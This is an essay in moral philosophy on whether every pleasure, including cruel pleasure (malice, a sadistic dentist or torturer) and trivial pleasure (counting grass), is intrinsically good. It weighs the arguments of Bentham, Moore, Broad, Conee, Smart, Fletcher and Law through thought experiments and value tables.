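# Pleasure in cruelty and in worthless things: is every pleasure good in itself?

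## The claim under test and how the objection works

Hedonism is the view that pleasure alone is good in itself and pain alone bad in itself. It is among the oldest doctrines that philosophers still defend. Heathwood (2013), in *Hedonism*, traces it to the Indian philosopher Cārvāka, around 600 BCE, and the Greek philosopher Aristippus. Many other philosophers agree that pleasure is good in itself but think that other things, such as knowledge or friendship, are too.

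Some pleasures make even that part hard to accept. *The Consistency of Qualitative Hedonism* (Fletcher, 2008) describes a dentist who has to pull a tooth. He does it as gently as he can, but he privately enjoys the pain he cannot spare the patient, who never notices his enjoyment. This is a cruel pleasure, a pleasure in another's suffering. A woman who spends an afternoon counting the blades of grass on a lawn, and enjoys every minute, has a trivial pleasure. Nobody is worse off because of either enjoyment. Is the dentist's pleasure good, considered on its own? Is the woman's as good as an equally strong and long pleasure in a symphony?

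### Good in what sense

A thing has intrinsic value when it is good for its own sake, apart from what it causes. (Fletcher and some others prefer the term "final value".) It has instrumental value when it is good because of what it leads to or prevents. Heathwood's example is medicine, which is good to take only because of something else, such as health. The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Intrinsic vs. Extrinsic Value* (2002) illustrates the difference by repeatedly asking why something is good. Helping people in need is good because it is good that they get what they need, and that may be good because it brings them pleasure. Eventually the only answer left is "it just is", and whatever the questioner is asking about at that point has intrinsic value. Because the two kinds of value are distinct, someone can call the dentist's pleasure intrinsically good and still think it dangerous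 for a dentist to enjoy other people's pain.

"Good" is also ambiguous between welfare value, which is how good something is for the person who has it, and impersonal value, which is how much better it makes the world, whoever has it. The two usually go together. But if John is a villain, his health is good for him, and yet, as the encyclopedia's entry points out, one might well deny that it is a good thing that he is healthy. Similarly, the dentist's pleasure might benefit him without making the world any better. A hedonist can hold the view about welfare, about impersonal value, or about both.

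Fletcher stresses that hedonism is a theory of what is good and doesn't imply any theory of right action. A hedonist can be a utilitarian and think that people should produce as much net pleasure as possible. A hedonist could also, somewhat unusually, agree with Robert Nozick that people's rights forbid certain acts however much good would come of them. So a hedonist can accept that a torturer's pleasure has value without accepting that he may torture.

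### Three claims

The hedonism that the cases test is really three claims:

1. The universal claim: every pleasure is intrinsically good, whatever a person takes it in.
2. The sole-good claim: nothing except pleasure is intrinsically good.
3. The proportionality claim: a pleasure's intrinsic value depends only on its amount, that is, its intensity and duration.

The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Hedonism* combines the universal and sole-good claims in the formula that "all and only" pleasure is good. The proportionality claim comes from Jeremy Bentham, the English philosopher and legal reformer, who thought that, prejudice apart, the children's game of push-pin was worth as much as music and poetry. On this claim, the value of a pleasure is a function of only its intensity and duration, *V* = *f*(*i*, *d*). Fletcher imagines one pleasure from reading Plato and another from skimming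 stones, each with an intensity of 10 and a duration of 20. The same inputs give the same output whatever *f* is, so the proportionality claim implies that the two pleasures are equally good.

The dentist's pleasure might be as good as any other pleasure of the same size, good but less good, worthless, or bad. The universal claim is false if his pleasure is worthless or bad, but this case does not refute it if his pleasure is merely less good. The proportionality claim is easier to refute, because it is false unless his pleasure is as good as an innocent one of the same size.

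Cruel pleasures threaten the universal claim because many people want to call them bad. Hardly anyone wants to call the pleasure of counting grass bad. People are more inclined to think it is worth less than the same amount of pleasure in a symphony, which means giving up only proportionality, the claim that equal amounts of pleasure are equally good. John Stuart Mill gave it up when he ranked some kinds of pleasure above others of equal amount, but he meant to keep the rest of the view. Base pleasures, which people take in something they think degrading, mostly raise the same problem as trivial ones, though some critics call them bad outright.

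Only something good that is not a pleasure could refute the sole-good claim, so none of these cases counts against it. Giving up hedonism therefore doesn't solve the problem of the dentist. According to the encyclopedia's entry on intrinsic value, most philosophers who have written on what has such value were not hedonists. The entry reproduces William Frankena's long list of intrinsic goods, which includes knowledge, beauty, love and freedom, and also "pleasures and satisfactions of all or certain kinds". The dispute is over whether to keep "all" or "certain". A pluralist who keeps "all" thinks, as Bentham did, that the dentist's pleasure is good.

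### What a pleasure is

Whether the dentist's pleasure can even come apart from the patient's pain depends on what pleasure is, and there are two main theories.

On felt-quality theories, an experience is a pleasure because of how it feels. G. E. Moore held the simplest version, that there is one distinctive feeling of pleasure, which chocolate, a solved problem and an enemy's downfall can all produce. Bramble's *The Role of Pleasure in Well-Being* also describes looser versions, including one on which pleasantness is a dimension along which experiences vary, as sounds vary in volume. On attitudinal theories, something is a pleasure because of a stance the person takes: liking an experience, wanting it, or being pleased that something is so.

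The usual complaint about the felt quality is that nobody can find it. Henry Sidgwick, a hedonist himself, looked for something that refined and coarse pleasures have in common and found nothing. Fred Feldman compared lying drowsily in the sun with drinking a cold beer on a hot day, and concluded that they do not feel at all alike. Heathwood asks whether a creature that had the alleged feeling of pleasure, but was in no way attracted to it, would really be enjoying itself.

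Bramble answers this complaint by arguing that people make large mistakes about their own experience even when they attend to it carefully, and that a feeling of pleasure might run all through an experience but be too faint to pick out. He also thinks that attitudinal theorists have the explanation backwards. In his view, people want an orgasm because it is pleasant, rather than finding it pleasant because they want it. And if a pleasure is a neutral sensation plus a liking for it, it is hard to say what the neutral sensation in plain euphoria would be. Neither side has a decisive argument here.

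The choice of theory matters because theories differ on whether the object of a pleasure, the thing someone takes pleasure in, is part of the pleasure itself. If pleasure is a single feeling, the dentist's pleasure is the same feeling as a sunbather's, and the patient's pain is only its cause. We can then imagine the pleasure without the pain, and it is hard to see what could be wrong with what remains. If the dentist's pleasure instead consists in his being pleased that the patient hurts, it can't exist without that object, just as a fear of spiders can't exist without being about spiders. The object need not be real, though. The encyclopedia's entry on hedonism gives the example of Al Gore, who might for a time have enjoyed winning the 2000 presidential election even though he didn't win it, and a sadist could likewise enjoy pain that nobody feels.

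"Attitudinal" also covers two ideas. On Heathwood's theory, as Bramble reports it, a pleasure is an experience that its subject wants, for its own sake and at that very moment, to be having. The dentist's attitude is then directed at the dentist's own experience, and again involves the patient only indirectly. Feldman's attitudinal pleasures are directed at the world, as when the dentist is pleased *that the patient hurts*. Bramble finds it odd to call such a state a pleasure at all.

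A theory of what pleasure is does not settle whether every pleasure is good. Moore thought pleasure was a single kind of feeling, but he still judged some enjoyments to be bad, because he was judging the whole made up of the feeling and its object. And someone who thinks pleasure is an attitude can still hold that being pleased is good whatever one is pleased about.

### Two tests

Moore proposed the isolation test for finding out whether something is good for its own sake. The test is to imagine that the thing exists entirely alone and ask whether it is good that it exists. He used his best-known illustration against Sidgwick, who had written that nobody would think it rational to aim at beauty in nature apart from any possible contemplation of it. In *Principia Ethica*, Moore (1903) asks the reader to picture a world as beautiful as possible, with mountains, sunsets and stars in perfect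 proportion, and then a world that is simply one heap of filth. No human being has ever seen or could ever see either world. Moore thought it better that the beautiful world should exist. If he is right, the sole-good claim is false, since neither world contains any pleasure to make the difference. An obvious worry is that anyone who runs the test has to picture the beautiful world, and so already enjoys it a little.

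Pleasures are hard to isolate. They cannot exist without someone to have them, and on an attitudinal theory they also involve their objects, at least as thoughts. Moore applied the isolation test to a whole universe of minds absorbed in cruelty. Roderick Chisholm first turned the test into a definition of intrinsic value, then changed the question after Eva Bodanszky and Earl Conee found faults in it. In his later version, one contemplates the thing as such, without its circumstances and consequences, and asks what attitude towards it would be fitting. One no longer has to imagine the thing existing alone, which makes the test easier to apply to a particular person's pleasure, such as a dentist's.

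The other method compares a matched pair, two cases that are alike except that only one contains the pleasure in question. For example, two people walk the same coastal path for an hour in the same weather and come home in the same health, but one enjoys the walk and the other feels nothing either way. If the hour with the enjoyment seems better, the enjoyment must be responsible, because nothing else differs.

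It is easy to build a bad pair. Fletcher's example is a comparison between someone who plays football with another person for pleasure and someone who tortures another person for a greater amount of pleasure. Of course the football seems better, but the act is different and so is the victim's pain, so the comparison shows nothing about the pleasure. In his proper pair the same person commits the same torture twice over:

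| | Torturer's pleasure | Victim's pain | Hedonist's total |
|---|---|---|---|
| Torture without enjoyment | 0 | −100 | −100 |
| Torture with enjoyment | 50 | −100 | −50 |

The victim must not be able to tell that the torturer is enjoying himself, or the pain would probably be greater in that case than in the other. If the pain is equal, a hedonist has to say that the enjoyed torture is the less bad outcome. Anyone who thinks it is just as bad, or worse, has a reason to doubt that every pleasure is good in itself.

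One can also reverse the method by holding the amount of pleasure fixed and varying something else. W. D. Ross compared two universes with equal totals of virtue, vice, pleasure and pain. In one, the virtuous are happy and the vicious are miserable; in the other, the reverse is true. Ross thought that very few people would hesitate to call the first much better. That judgment is evidence against the sole-good claim but not against the universal claim.

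The two tests can give different results for the same pleasure. A matched pair compares wholes, and Moore thought that the value of a whole can differ from the sum of the values its parts have on their own. He called such a whole an organic unity. If he was right, the enjoyed torture could be worse than the unenjoyed one even though the pleasure, taken alone, is good. A defender of the universal claim can always fall back on this view, but can then no longer add up pleasures and pains as in the table.

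### Plato, Aristotle and Bentham

The objection is much older than the tests. In Plato's *Gorgias*, Callicles says that the good life consists in having large desires and satisfying them. Socrates asks whether a man with an itch could live happily by scratching as much as he liked all his life. Callicles says that such a life would be both pleasant and happy. Socrates then turns from a trivial pleasure to a base one and asks about the catamite, the passive partner in sex between men, whom Athenians generally despised. Callicles asks Socrates if he isn't ashamed to bring up such things. When Socrates presses him to say whether the pleasant and the good are the same, Callicles says they are, to avoid contradicting himself. Socrates accuses him of speaking against his own convictions.

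The scratcher is not a very good test case, because he needs the itch and so his pleasure comes mixed with discomfort. The catamite's shamefulness reflects Athenian attitudes as much as it does the nature of pleasure. Callicles eventually gives way and says that of course some pleasures are better and others worse. But Socrates immediately explains the good ones as those that do some good, such as producing health, and the bad ones as those that do harm, which a hedonist could accept.

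In Book 10 of the *Nicomachean Ethics*, Aristotle argues that each activity has its own pleasure, which is good if the activity is worthy and bad if it is unworthy. His reason is that the pleasure and the activity are closely connected, so closely that some people think they are the same thing, though Aristotle does not. People who enjoy geometry get better at it, and people who love the flute cannot follow a discussion while someone is playing. On this view, the pleasure of a cruel act is not a neutral feeling that can be valued apart from the act.

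Earlier in the same book, Aristotle offers several answers to people who cite disgraceful pleasures as proof that pleasure is not a good. Perhaps such things are not really pleasant, but only pleasant to people in a bad condition, just as things taste wrong to the sick. Perhaps the pleasure is desirable but not from that source, just as wealth is desirable but not as the reward of betrayal. Or perhaps pleasures differ in kind. The comparison with wealth fits the universal claim, since wealth gained by betrayal is still wealth. Aristotle also remarks that no one would choose to enjoy some most disgraceful act even if no pain ever followed. This at least rules out painful consequences, which Socrates had not done. But a person might refuse because the act is disgraceful, and we would learn little about the enjoyment from that.

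Bentham (1789) takes the opposite side in *An Introduction to the Principles of Morals and Legislation*. He holds that pleasure is in itself a good, indeed the only good, and that this is true of every sort of pleasure. He infers that no motive is bad in itself, since every motive is ultimately the prospect of some pleasure or pain. A footnote considers the hardest case, a man who acts from malice or cruelty and enjoys the thought of his adversary's pain. Bentham writes that "even this wretched pleasure, taken by itself, is good". He allows that such a pleasure might be weak or brief, and that bad consequences are likely to follow, but until they do, he considers it as good as any other pleasure that is not more intense. He therefore accepts both the universal claim and the proportionality claim, even for malicious pleasure. His only argument in the passage is that otherwise the words good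 and evil have no meaning, but people who call the pleasure of malice evil seem to use the word without difficulty.

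## Arguments from pleasure taken in cruelty

Someone who thinks Bentham was wrong about malice still has to decide whether cruel pleasure is merely less good than innocent pleasure, worthless, or bad. Fletcher compares two tortures that each involve 100 units of pain, only one of which also involves 50 units of pleasure. If values add up, the torture with pleasure is less bad than the other on the first view, equally bad on the second, and worse on the third.

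| Verdict on the torturer's pleasure | Value of the enjoyed torture | Compared with the unenjoyed torture (−100) |
|---|---|---|
| As good as any other of its size (Bentham) | −50 | Better by 50 |
| Good, but less good | Between −100 and −50 | Better by less than 50 |
| Worthless | −100 | Equally bad |
| Positively bad | Below −100 | Worse |

### Moore's universe of cruel minds

Moore argues that cruel enjoyment is positively bad in *The Ideal*, the final chapter of *Principia Ethica*. He thinks that the greatest evils, with the exception of pain, have the same structure as the greatest goods. Each consists of awareness of some object together with an emotion towards it, and neither part is very good or very bad without the other. Enjoyment and admiration belong to the best states of mind when their object is beautiful or good. When their object is evil or ugly, the same emotions belong to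 some of the worst. Cruelty is Moore's clearest example, because enjoying other people's pain is essential to it. (His other example is lasciviousness, which is a good deal less persuasive.)

The argument goes like this:

1. Imagine a man whose mind contains nothing but cruelty, in its worst form.
2. Now imagine a universe of such minds and nothing else, with no hope that any of them will ever notice or feel anything different.
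3. Compare that universe with no universe at all. Moore thinks we cannot avoid judging that the universe of cruel minds is far worse.
4. This judgment cannot rest on what cruelty leads to, since it leads to nothing else here. So cruelty is bad in itself, and not only as a means.

A hedonist has to reject step 3. These minds feel only pleasure, and plenty of it, so on the hedonist's view their universe should be much better than nothing. On a strict reading, it also contains no victims, because a mind that feels only cruel delight is not in agony. The agony that delights it must therefore be imaginary, though Moore doesn't remark on this.

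A universe of cruel minds differs from an empty one in more than its cruelty, so a preference for the empty universe may partly reflect something else. A universe of minds that enjoy counting grass for ever and never notice anything else also sounds bleak, and some people might prefer nothing at all. A fairer comparison is between the cruel minds and the grass-counters, with the same amount of pleasure in each universe. Moore would probably expect few readers to be indifferent between the two, and it is hard to disagree with him. But that comparison supports only the mildest verdict, that cruel pleasure is less good than innocent pleasure. To show that cruel pleasure is bad, Moore needs a case in which removing the pleasure makes things better.

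### More delight, and imaginary pain

Moore expects the objection that, even in this isolated case, we may be condemning the pain of the people whom the cruel minds enjoy contemplating, and not the enjoyment. He gives two answers in *The Ideal*.

The first argument is that if the amount of pain stays the same, more delight in it makes things worse. Suppose two torturers each inflict 100 units of pain, and one gets 10 units of pleasure from it while the other gets 60. A hedonist who weighs pleasure and pain equally puts the totals at −90 and −40, so the keener torturer's case is better by 50. Moore thinks that nobody who reflects can avoid the opposite judgment. If he is right, we must be condemning something besides the victims' pain, which is the same in both cases. The extra delight would also make the situation worse, which is the harshest of the three verdicts.

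Moore himself complicates this answer by adding that cruelty always seems to include some specific emotion, besides enjoyment, that is not part of any good state in the same way, and that this emotion makes the whole worse. He doesn't say what the emotion is. If it is something like hostility, the keener torturer probably has more of it, and the hostility might account for the extra badness. A clean comparison would hold the hostility fixed while increasing the delight, and it is not obvious that anyone can imagine that.

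Moore's second answer is that the cruel state of mind is just as odious when the pain is purely imaginary. He counts pain as a great evil, so he can still say that a real torture is worse overall than a fantasy of one. If this answer is right, cruelty can be bad when nobody suffers, and a hedonist can't explain its badness by the victim's pain. (J. J. C. Smart, a utilitarian, later imagined a deluded sadist of this kind and drew the opposite conclusion.) But the answer doesn't establish that the pleasure is what makes the state bad. To show that, Moore has to combine his two answers in a case where two people imagine the same agony, which nobody feels, and one of them enjoys it more. The hedonist can count only the pleasure here, so hedonism is false if the state with more pleasure is worse.

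Moore claims more than he needs when he says that imaginary cruelty is *equally* bad, since his argument only requires the fantasy to be bad at all. Elsewhere he thinks it matters whether the object is real. The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Moore's Moral Philosophy* (2005) describes his view that admiring real beauty is significantly better than admiring imagined beauty, and he also thinks that hating something good is worse if the good thing exists. His only reason for treating cruelty differently is that he can't detect a difference between the real and imaginary cases.

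Later in the chapter, Moore considers a villain whose hatred succeeds. We do not find the hatred any less vile, he writes, because the villain takes "the keenest delight in it". This judgment alone supports only the claim that the delight is worthless, not that it makes the situation worse. But Moore immediately adds that pleasure in such a state always makes the whole worse. He also claims that adding pain to a wicked state of mind makes it better as a whole, though very intense pain may do more harm than good, and he uses this claim to defend retributive punishment. One can accept the claim about pleasure and reject the one about pain, but a reader who distrusts the desire to see the wicked suffer might wonder whether the same desire explains the dislike of seeing them happy.

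These arguments all rest on intuition, and Moore would have accepted that. According to the Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy, he held that we do not infer what is intrinsically good from anything else, and he called attempts to argue for such claims a sign of "confusion". But he didn't think intuition was infallible. A hedonist who cannot argue Moore out of his judgment can still try to explain why Moore would make it even if it were false.

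### Broad on malice

Broad (1930), in *Five Types of Ethical Theory*, gives a simpler version of the argument that doesn't involve universes. He argues against Sidgwick's view that only the pleasantness or painfulness of an experience affects its intrinsic value. Because this is a general claim, one counterexample is enough to refute it.

Broad's counterexample is malice, in which someone perceives or thinks of another person's undeserved misfortunes with pleasure. He thinks it plain that this state of mind is intrinsically bad, "not merely in spite of, but because of, its pleasantness", and that it is worse in proportion to the pleasure's intensity. Malice tends to increase human misery, but he thinks we would condemn it even if we were sure that it could never do any harm.

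The word "undeserved" excludes the satisfaction people take in seeing a criminal punished, which many of them think proper and which Moore's broader phrase about enjoying "pain in other people" would cover. Broad's malicious man also needn't have done anything. He might read in the newspaper that a blameless neighbour has gone bankrupt and enjoy the news, so the case avoids the worry that we are condemning a wrong act rather than his pleasure.

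Broad concludes from this example that malice is bad because it combines pleasure with the thought of someone's misfortune. Pleasantness alone can't make it bad, because many pleasant states are good. The reason can't be just that it is about a misfortune, since there is nothing intrinsically bad about thinking of the same misfortune with sorrow. More generally, he suggests that an experience with two features might be good, while one that shares only one of those features might be bad or neutral.

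If we accept this, malicious pleasure is positively bad, and more of it is worse. The only support is again an intuition. Broad says that everyone must in the end decide such questions by "direct inspection", and he states his key claims as rhetorical questions.

Broad has a separate argument that hedonists are no better off. No experience is merely pleasant, just as nothing can be white without having some shape and size, so nobody can inspect bare pleasure and see that it is good. At most, a hedonist can show, for each other feature of experience, that a pleasant experience can have value without it. This doesn't show that pleasantness is sufficient for value, because a pleasant experience might still need one or another of those features. In Broad's comparison, a round thing need not have any particular area, but it must have some area. Bentham asked us to take the pleasure of malice "by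 itself", but on this view no such experience exists. A hedonist can still maintain that pleasantness is what makes experiences good, but can't claim to have observed it doing so alone.

### Conee's answer

In *Pleasure and Intrinsic Goodness*, Conee (1980) replies on the hedonist's behalf. He concedes that the intuition exists and that nobody can refute it outright. But people sometimes mistake a bad inference for an intuition. For example, someone standing on the ground may find it obvious that he isn't moving, when he knows only that he isn't moving relative to the ground. Conee looks for a similar mistake about malice, and begins by distinguishing two states that "malice" could describe.

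In one case, Robinson takes pleasure in what he *knows* to be Smith's undeserved misfortune. Since he knows of it, the misfortune is real, and a hedonist can count it as bad. Conee gives Robinson 2 units of pleasure per second and Smith 1 unit of pain per second, each for 2 seconds, for a total of 4 units of pleasure and 2 of pain. If pain counts equally, the total value is 4 − 2 = 2, and the whole is good. But a hedonist may hold that a unit of pain is twice as bad as a unit of pleasure is good, which makes the total 4 − (2 × 2) = 0. If pain counts for even more, the total is negative, so a hedonist can agree that this kind of malice is bad on the whole.

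In the other state, Robinson takes pleasure in what he merely *believes* to be Smith's undeserved misfortune, which may not be real. Conee offers several explanations of why this might seem bad even if it isn't. We tend to assume that beliefs are true, so we half-imagine a real misfortune. We also picture what usually accompanies malice, such as the painful episode that provoked it, the malicious person's qualms and despair, and his misery at other people's good luck. Malice is evidence of a bad character. It is also unpleasant to think about, so our displeasure might be producing the intuition. Conee doubts that the state still seems intrinsically bad once we discount all this, and he concludes that the objection is "not decisive".

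Giving pain extra weight doesn't rebut Moore's first answer. Let the value of the whole be *V* = *p* − *wq*, where *p* is the pleasure, *q* the pain and *w* the weight the hedonist gives to pain. If *q* stays the same, *V* goes up whenever *p* goes up, whatever *w* is. So the hedonist still has to say that more delight in the same suffering is an improvement.

Appealing to the evils that usually accompany malice does not help much either. Conee says that these evils tend to get worse as the pleasure increases, and that this explains why more intense malice seems worse. He offers no evidence for this, and one would expect qualms to lessen as the pleasure increases. Suppose two people are equally pleased at a neighbour's bankruptcy, but only one feels guilty about it. The guiltless one has less pain, but his state of mind seems nastier. If we were responding to the malicious person's own unhappiness,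 we would think the guilty one's state was worse.

Character is a more promising explanation, because keen delight in misfortune suggests a worse person than mild delight. Conee says that hedonists could count the existence of a bad person as intrinsically bad. Those who think that pain is the *only* intrinsic evil can't say that, but they can use Conee's other suggestion, that calling someone a bad person need not be a claim about intrinsic value. We can test this explanation by removing the bad character. Suppose that a drug makes a kind woman delight in a stranger's bankruptcy for ten seconds, after which she is herself again. We are still tempted to call those ten seconds bad, but much less than we would be if a man always took such delight in misfortune. So character probably explains some of the intuition, and perhaps a lot of it.

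It is risky for a hedonist to explain the intuition against malicious pleasure by our own displeasure at thinking about malice. We also enjoy thinking about a child having fun at the beach, and if the displeasure discredits the first judgment, our enjoyment should discredit the judgment that the child's pleasure is good. Skelton (2019), in *Late Utilitarian Moral Theory and Its Development*, makes a similar point about Sidgwick's attack on common-sense morality, warning that an account of where rival intuitions come from may discredit the ones its author needs. Skelton also thinks that explaining away rival intuitions has become the standard way to defend hedonism, and that Moore would probably reply that he was more confident of his intuitions than of any such explanation.

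When Conee quotes Broad's objection, he also runs two sentences together and leaves out the claim that malice is bad *because of* its pleasantness. He addresses the related point about intensity only in a parenthesis. He does show that malice is not the perfectly plain counterexample Broad took it to be, since some of our reaction to it has other sources, but he doesn't show that those sources explain the whole reaction.

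Fletcher's example of a dentist who enjoys causing pain, but only pain he has to cause, supports a similarly modest conclusion. Calling his pleasure good seems less absurd than calling a torturer's pleasure good. This suggests that our reaction to torture is partly a reaction to pointless suffering. Fletcher admits that some people will still prefer a dentist who feels nothing when he causes pain.

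### Bad on balance, or bad in every respect

The claim that cruel pleasure is positively bad can be read in two ways. Hiller (2012) explains in *The Unusual Logic of Hurka's Recursive Account* that, on the philosopher Thomas Hurka's account, pleasure is good and pleasure in something evil is evil. A sadist's pleasure is therefore good as a pleasure and evil as a love of evil. If each unit of it contributes 1 unit of good and 1.6 units of bad, then 50 units contribute 50 − 80 = −30, and the pleasure is bad on balance. On the other reading, pleasure in something evil is not good in any respect. Hiller prefers this reading, partly because it seems odd for one state to be both good and evil, and argues that it can avoid the circularity that Hurka finds in it.

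Moore's and Broad's cases cannot settle which reading is right, because Hurka's account also allows that a universe of cruel minds may be worse than no universe at all, and that each extra unit of delight makes things worse, here by 0.6. Someone could therefore accept all of Moore's and Broad's judgments about malice and still agree with Bentham that there is something good in it, as long as they accept that the pleasure always brings a greater evil with it.

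## The reply that only the effects are bad

A hedonist has to reject both readings. According to hedonism, a cruel pleasure is good in itself, and anything bad about it lies in what produces it or what follows from it. This is the effects reply, which Bentham gave when he called even the pleasure of malice good. But he didn't explain why the pleasure disgusts nearly everyone if it is good. The best-known explanation comes from J. J. C. Smart.

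### A happy sadist, alone

Smart and Williams (1973), in *Utilitarianism for and against*, split the work between them: Smart defends utilitarianism in the first half of the book and Bernard Williams attacks it in the second. Before he gets to right and wrong actions, Smart asks which consequences are good, and in particular whether a pleasant state of mind could be worthless, or even bad, when we ignore everything it leads to. He answers by comparing three universes:

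- One contains a single sentient being, who falsely believes that there are others and that they are in exquisite torment. The thought delights him.
- Another contains no sentient being at all.
- Another contains a single being with the same false belief, who grieves over the tortures he imagines.

Smart prefers the universe with the deluded sadist. "After all he is happy", and since nobody else exists, "what harm can he do?"

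If the sadist's delight is worth 10 and the griever's sorrow is worth −10, a hedonist must value the sadist's universe at 10, the empty one at 0 and the griever's at −10. The griever's universe ranks below the empty one because his grief is painful and helps nobody. Many readers will think this ranking has the sadist and the griever the wrong way round. The griever feels what a decent person would feel if the belief were true, but the belief is false and he spends his whole existence in misery because of it.

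Only the comparison with the empty universe tests whether the sadist's pleasure is good. Someone could think that the griever's universe is the worst of the three and that an empty universe is still better than the sadist's. That person would agree with Smart about the griever and with Moore about cruelty.

Smart's two reasons don't do much to support his verdict. Earlier in the same chapter he argues that the word "happy" partly expresses approval. A speaker who calls someone happy must be content at the prospect of that person being in that state of mind, and of being in it himself. Few readers are content at the prospect of becoming a deluded sadist. Smart replies that even Moore would call the sadist happy, so the word must also be partly descriptive. That seems right, but then "he is happy" means little more than that the sadist is contented and enjoying himself, which Moore never denied.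 The question about harm concerns effects, but Moore claimed that such a state is bad even without any.

### Electric shocks and cheese

Smart admits that he recoils too, or at least that it is difficult not to, but he thinks he can explain why. If someone had given us an electric shock whenever we tasted cheese throughout our childhood, we would now find cheese disgusting as soon as we tasted it, without having to think about shocks. Smart argues that we have come to find sadism repugnant in the same immediate way because sadists in our universe "invariably do harm".

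He adds that the repugnance could change. We would feel better disposed towards sadists if some extraordinary law of psychology meant that a sadist was always "confounded by his own knavish tricks" and did a great deal of good. Likewise, a person who hated cheese could get over it by taking a course in which the taste always came with something pleasant.

The rest of the explanation concerns the word "bad", which people use both when they dislike a thing for itself and when they dislike what it leads to. They can usually tell the two apart. Ambition, for example, produces both discoveries and wars, so it is natural to ask what one thinks of ambition in itself. But when a state of mind nearly always has bad effects, people rarely ask this, and Smart thinks they can then easily mistake an extrinsic distaste for an intrinsic one.

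Put together, the argument is:

1. In our world, people who enjoy others' suffering nearly always do harm.
2. When something regularly accompanies harm, people come to feel an immediate repugnance towards it, and they go on feeling it when the harm is absent.
3. When a state of mind nearly always has bad effects, people also easily mistake their dislike of the effects for a dislike of the state itself.
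4. So people would recoil from the deluded sadist's pleasure, and call it bad in itself, whether or not it was.
5. So the fact that they recoil is not good evidence that his pleasure is intrinsically bad.

Philosophers call this a debunking argument. It undermines a belief by explaining, without assuming that the belief is true, how people came to hold it. Conee defended hedonism with the same type of argument, attributing our judgement against malicious pleasure to the things we imagine going along with malice. A careful reader could answer that argument by imagining the case more precisely. Smart's is harder to answer, because someone with a conditioned disgust for cheese will still feel it after being told, truthfully, that the electricity is off.

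Even if every step is correct, the argument only removes a reason for calling the sadist's pleasure bad. It doesn't show that the pleasure is good, because it might be neither good nor bad. At the end, Smart says only that it "does not seem so absurd" to hold that no pleasures are intrinsically bad. The claim that every pleasure is good is stronger. To support it, he has to rely on his preference for the sadist's universe over the empty one, and the cheese example won't persuade people who don't share that preference.

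### Does the explanation fit?

To make the argument work, a hedonist has to show that cruel pleasure is associated with harm, that this association produces our judgment that the pleasure is bad, and that the judgment would fade without the association.

The association is clear for torturers, but less clear for people who merely enjoy bad news about others. Law (2008), in *Evil Pleasure is Good for You!*, remarks that few people have never felt schadenfreude, and most schadenfreude goes no further than a private smile at a rival's bad review. So most people know from experience that a cruel pleasure can come and go without hurting anyone, and they should have had some practice judging it apart from its effects. A hedonist could reply that we disapprove of private smiles much less than of torturers' delight, as we would expect if the explanation were right. But the smile is also a much smaller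 pleasure, and Moore thinks smaller cruel pleasures are less bad, so he would also expect us to disapprove of it less.

It is harder to show that the association produces the judgment. Forgetfulness rarely does anybody any good and often does harm, but a universe containing only one forgetful being, who keeps letting imaginary pots boil over, doesn't strike anyone as vile. Association with harm therefore can't be enough. Perhaps we learn to hate harm that somebody wants, which is more frightening than an accident and harder to guard against. That would be a reasonable amendment, though it makes the explanation somewhat different from the cheese story. Most of Smart's readers also haven't had anything like the shocks. They have never met a torturer, and they learned about cruelty from parents, history books and films. They also learned that cruelty is wrong, and why, and if that lesson was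 true, it matters very little that they had to be taught it.

The universe in which sadists always do good is a poor test of whether our disapproval of their state of mind would fade. We would feel better disposed towards sadists there because they would be so useful. Moore could welcome their usefulness and still think their state of mind bad in itself, as someone might be glad of a vain man's donations without thinking any better of vanity. Smart's course of treatment for cheese-haters, which he calls de-conditioning, pairs cheese with pleasant things, so it is conditioning in the opposite direction. A similar course in cruelty would presumably work as well, but we would not trust the opinion that people who had taken it held of the deluded sadist more than our own.

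The charge of confusion is also hard to support against the philosophers who made the objection. Moore's argument in *The Ideal* depends on the difference between what is bad as a means and what is bad in itself, and he imagined a universe designed to exclude bad effects. He might have been conditioned to dislike cruelty, like anyone else, but he can hardly have overlooked the distinction.

### Pairs of cases

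The other way to defend the effects reply is to identify and remove the things besides pleasure that might be affecting our judgment. Fletcher does this with his pair of equally painful tortures, only one of which the torturer enjoys. He thinks three things illegitimately turn us against the torturer's pleasure: the wrongness of the act, the badness of the agent's character, and the fact that the pain is needless.

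He keeps the act the same in both cases, so a hedonist can call the torture wrong in each.

Fletcher borrows from Smart an account of how a judgment about character becomes a judgment about pleasure. A person who can enjoy torture is likely to cause pain, so the disposition to enjoy it is bad as a means. Because the disposition is nearly always bad as a means, we come to think it bad in itself, and then we think the same of the pleasure that goes with it. A hedonist agrees that the disposition is bad as a means but thinks that both later steps are mistakes.

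To remove needless pain from the example, Fletcher compares a sadistic dentist with an ordinary one who causes the same unavoidable pain and feels nothing. Because we judge the sadistic dentist's pleasure less harshly than a torturer's, Fletcher infers that needless pain was distorting our view of the torturer.

This inference seems odd. The pain is just as needless whether or not the torturer enjoys it, and the act is much the same, so neither can easily explain why anyone would prefer the torture without the pleasure. Both might make us too upset to compare the two cases calmly. But of the three influences, only character differs between the cases, since one torturer enjoys what he does and the other doesn't.

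The dentist and the torturer differ in more than whether the pain they cause is necessary. The dentist is trying to help, he is as gentle as he can be, and his patient presumably agreed to the treatment. Any of these differences might make us more lenient toward him.

Fletcher claims very little for the example. He says that he can't make malicious pleasures "entirely intuitively acceptable", only that the dentist example makes it "less obviously counterintuitive" to give them value. At one point he says outright that the dentist's pleasure has some value, but he ends by calling such pleasures "plausible candidates" for it and the case perhaps a first step towards a defence of hedonism. He concludes that people who reject hedonism shouldn't say that malicious pleasures *never* have value. A hedonist needs much more than this, since hedonism requires even the torturer's pleasure to be good,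 and no less good than an innocent one of the same size.

Law has a case with the same structure, and it pulls the other way. A superhero fights crime, which sometimes means hurting criminals. He never hurts them more than he must, but he enjoys it. Now compare two possible worlds that differ only in whether he is sadistic. The criminals suffer equally in both, and he achieves the same good results. A utilitarian who counts his pleasure has to say that the world with the sadistic superhero is better, and Law thinks that this seems wrong. He notes the resemblance to the deluded sadist and comments that Smart offered his example in support of utilitarianism, "but that's often not the effect it achieves". (Law's own conclusion, reached on other grounds, is that the sadist's pleasure does benefit the sadist.)

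Surprisingly, the superhero looks worse than the dentist. In both cases the pain is necessary and the act is right, and the superhero's victims, unlike the dental patient, have arguably done something to deserve it. This may be partly because the two philosophers ask different questions. Fletcher mostly asks whether it would be absurd to give the dentist's pleasure *some* value, and it is easy to say no. Law asks which of two whole worlds is better, and people who don't mind the dentist's private enjoyment may still not want to say that it improves the world.

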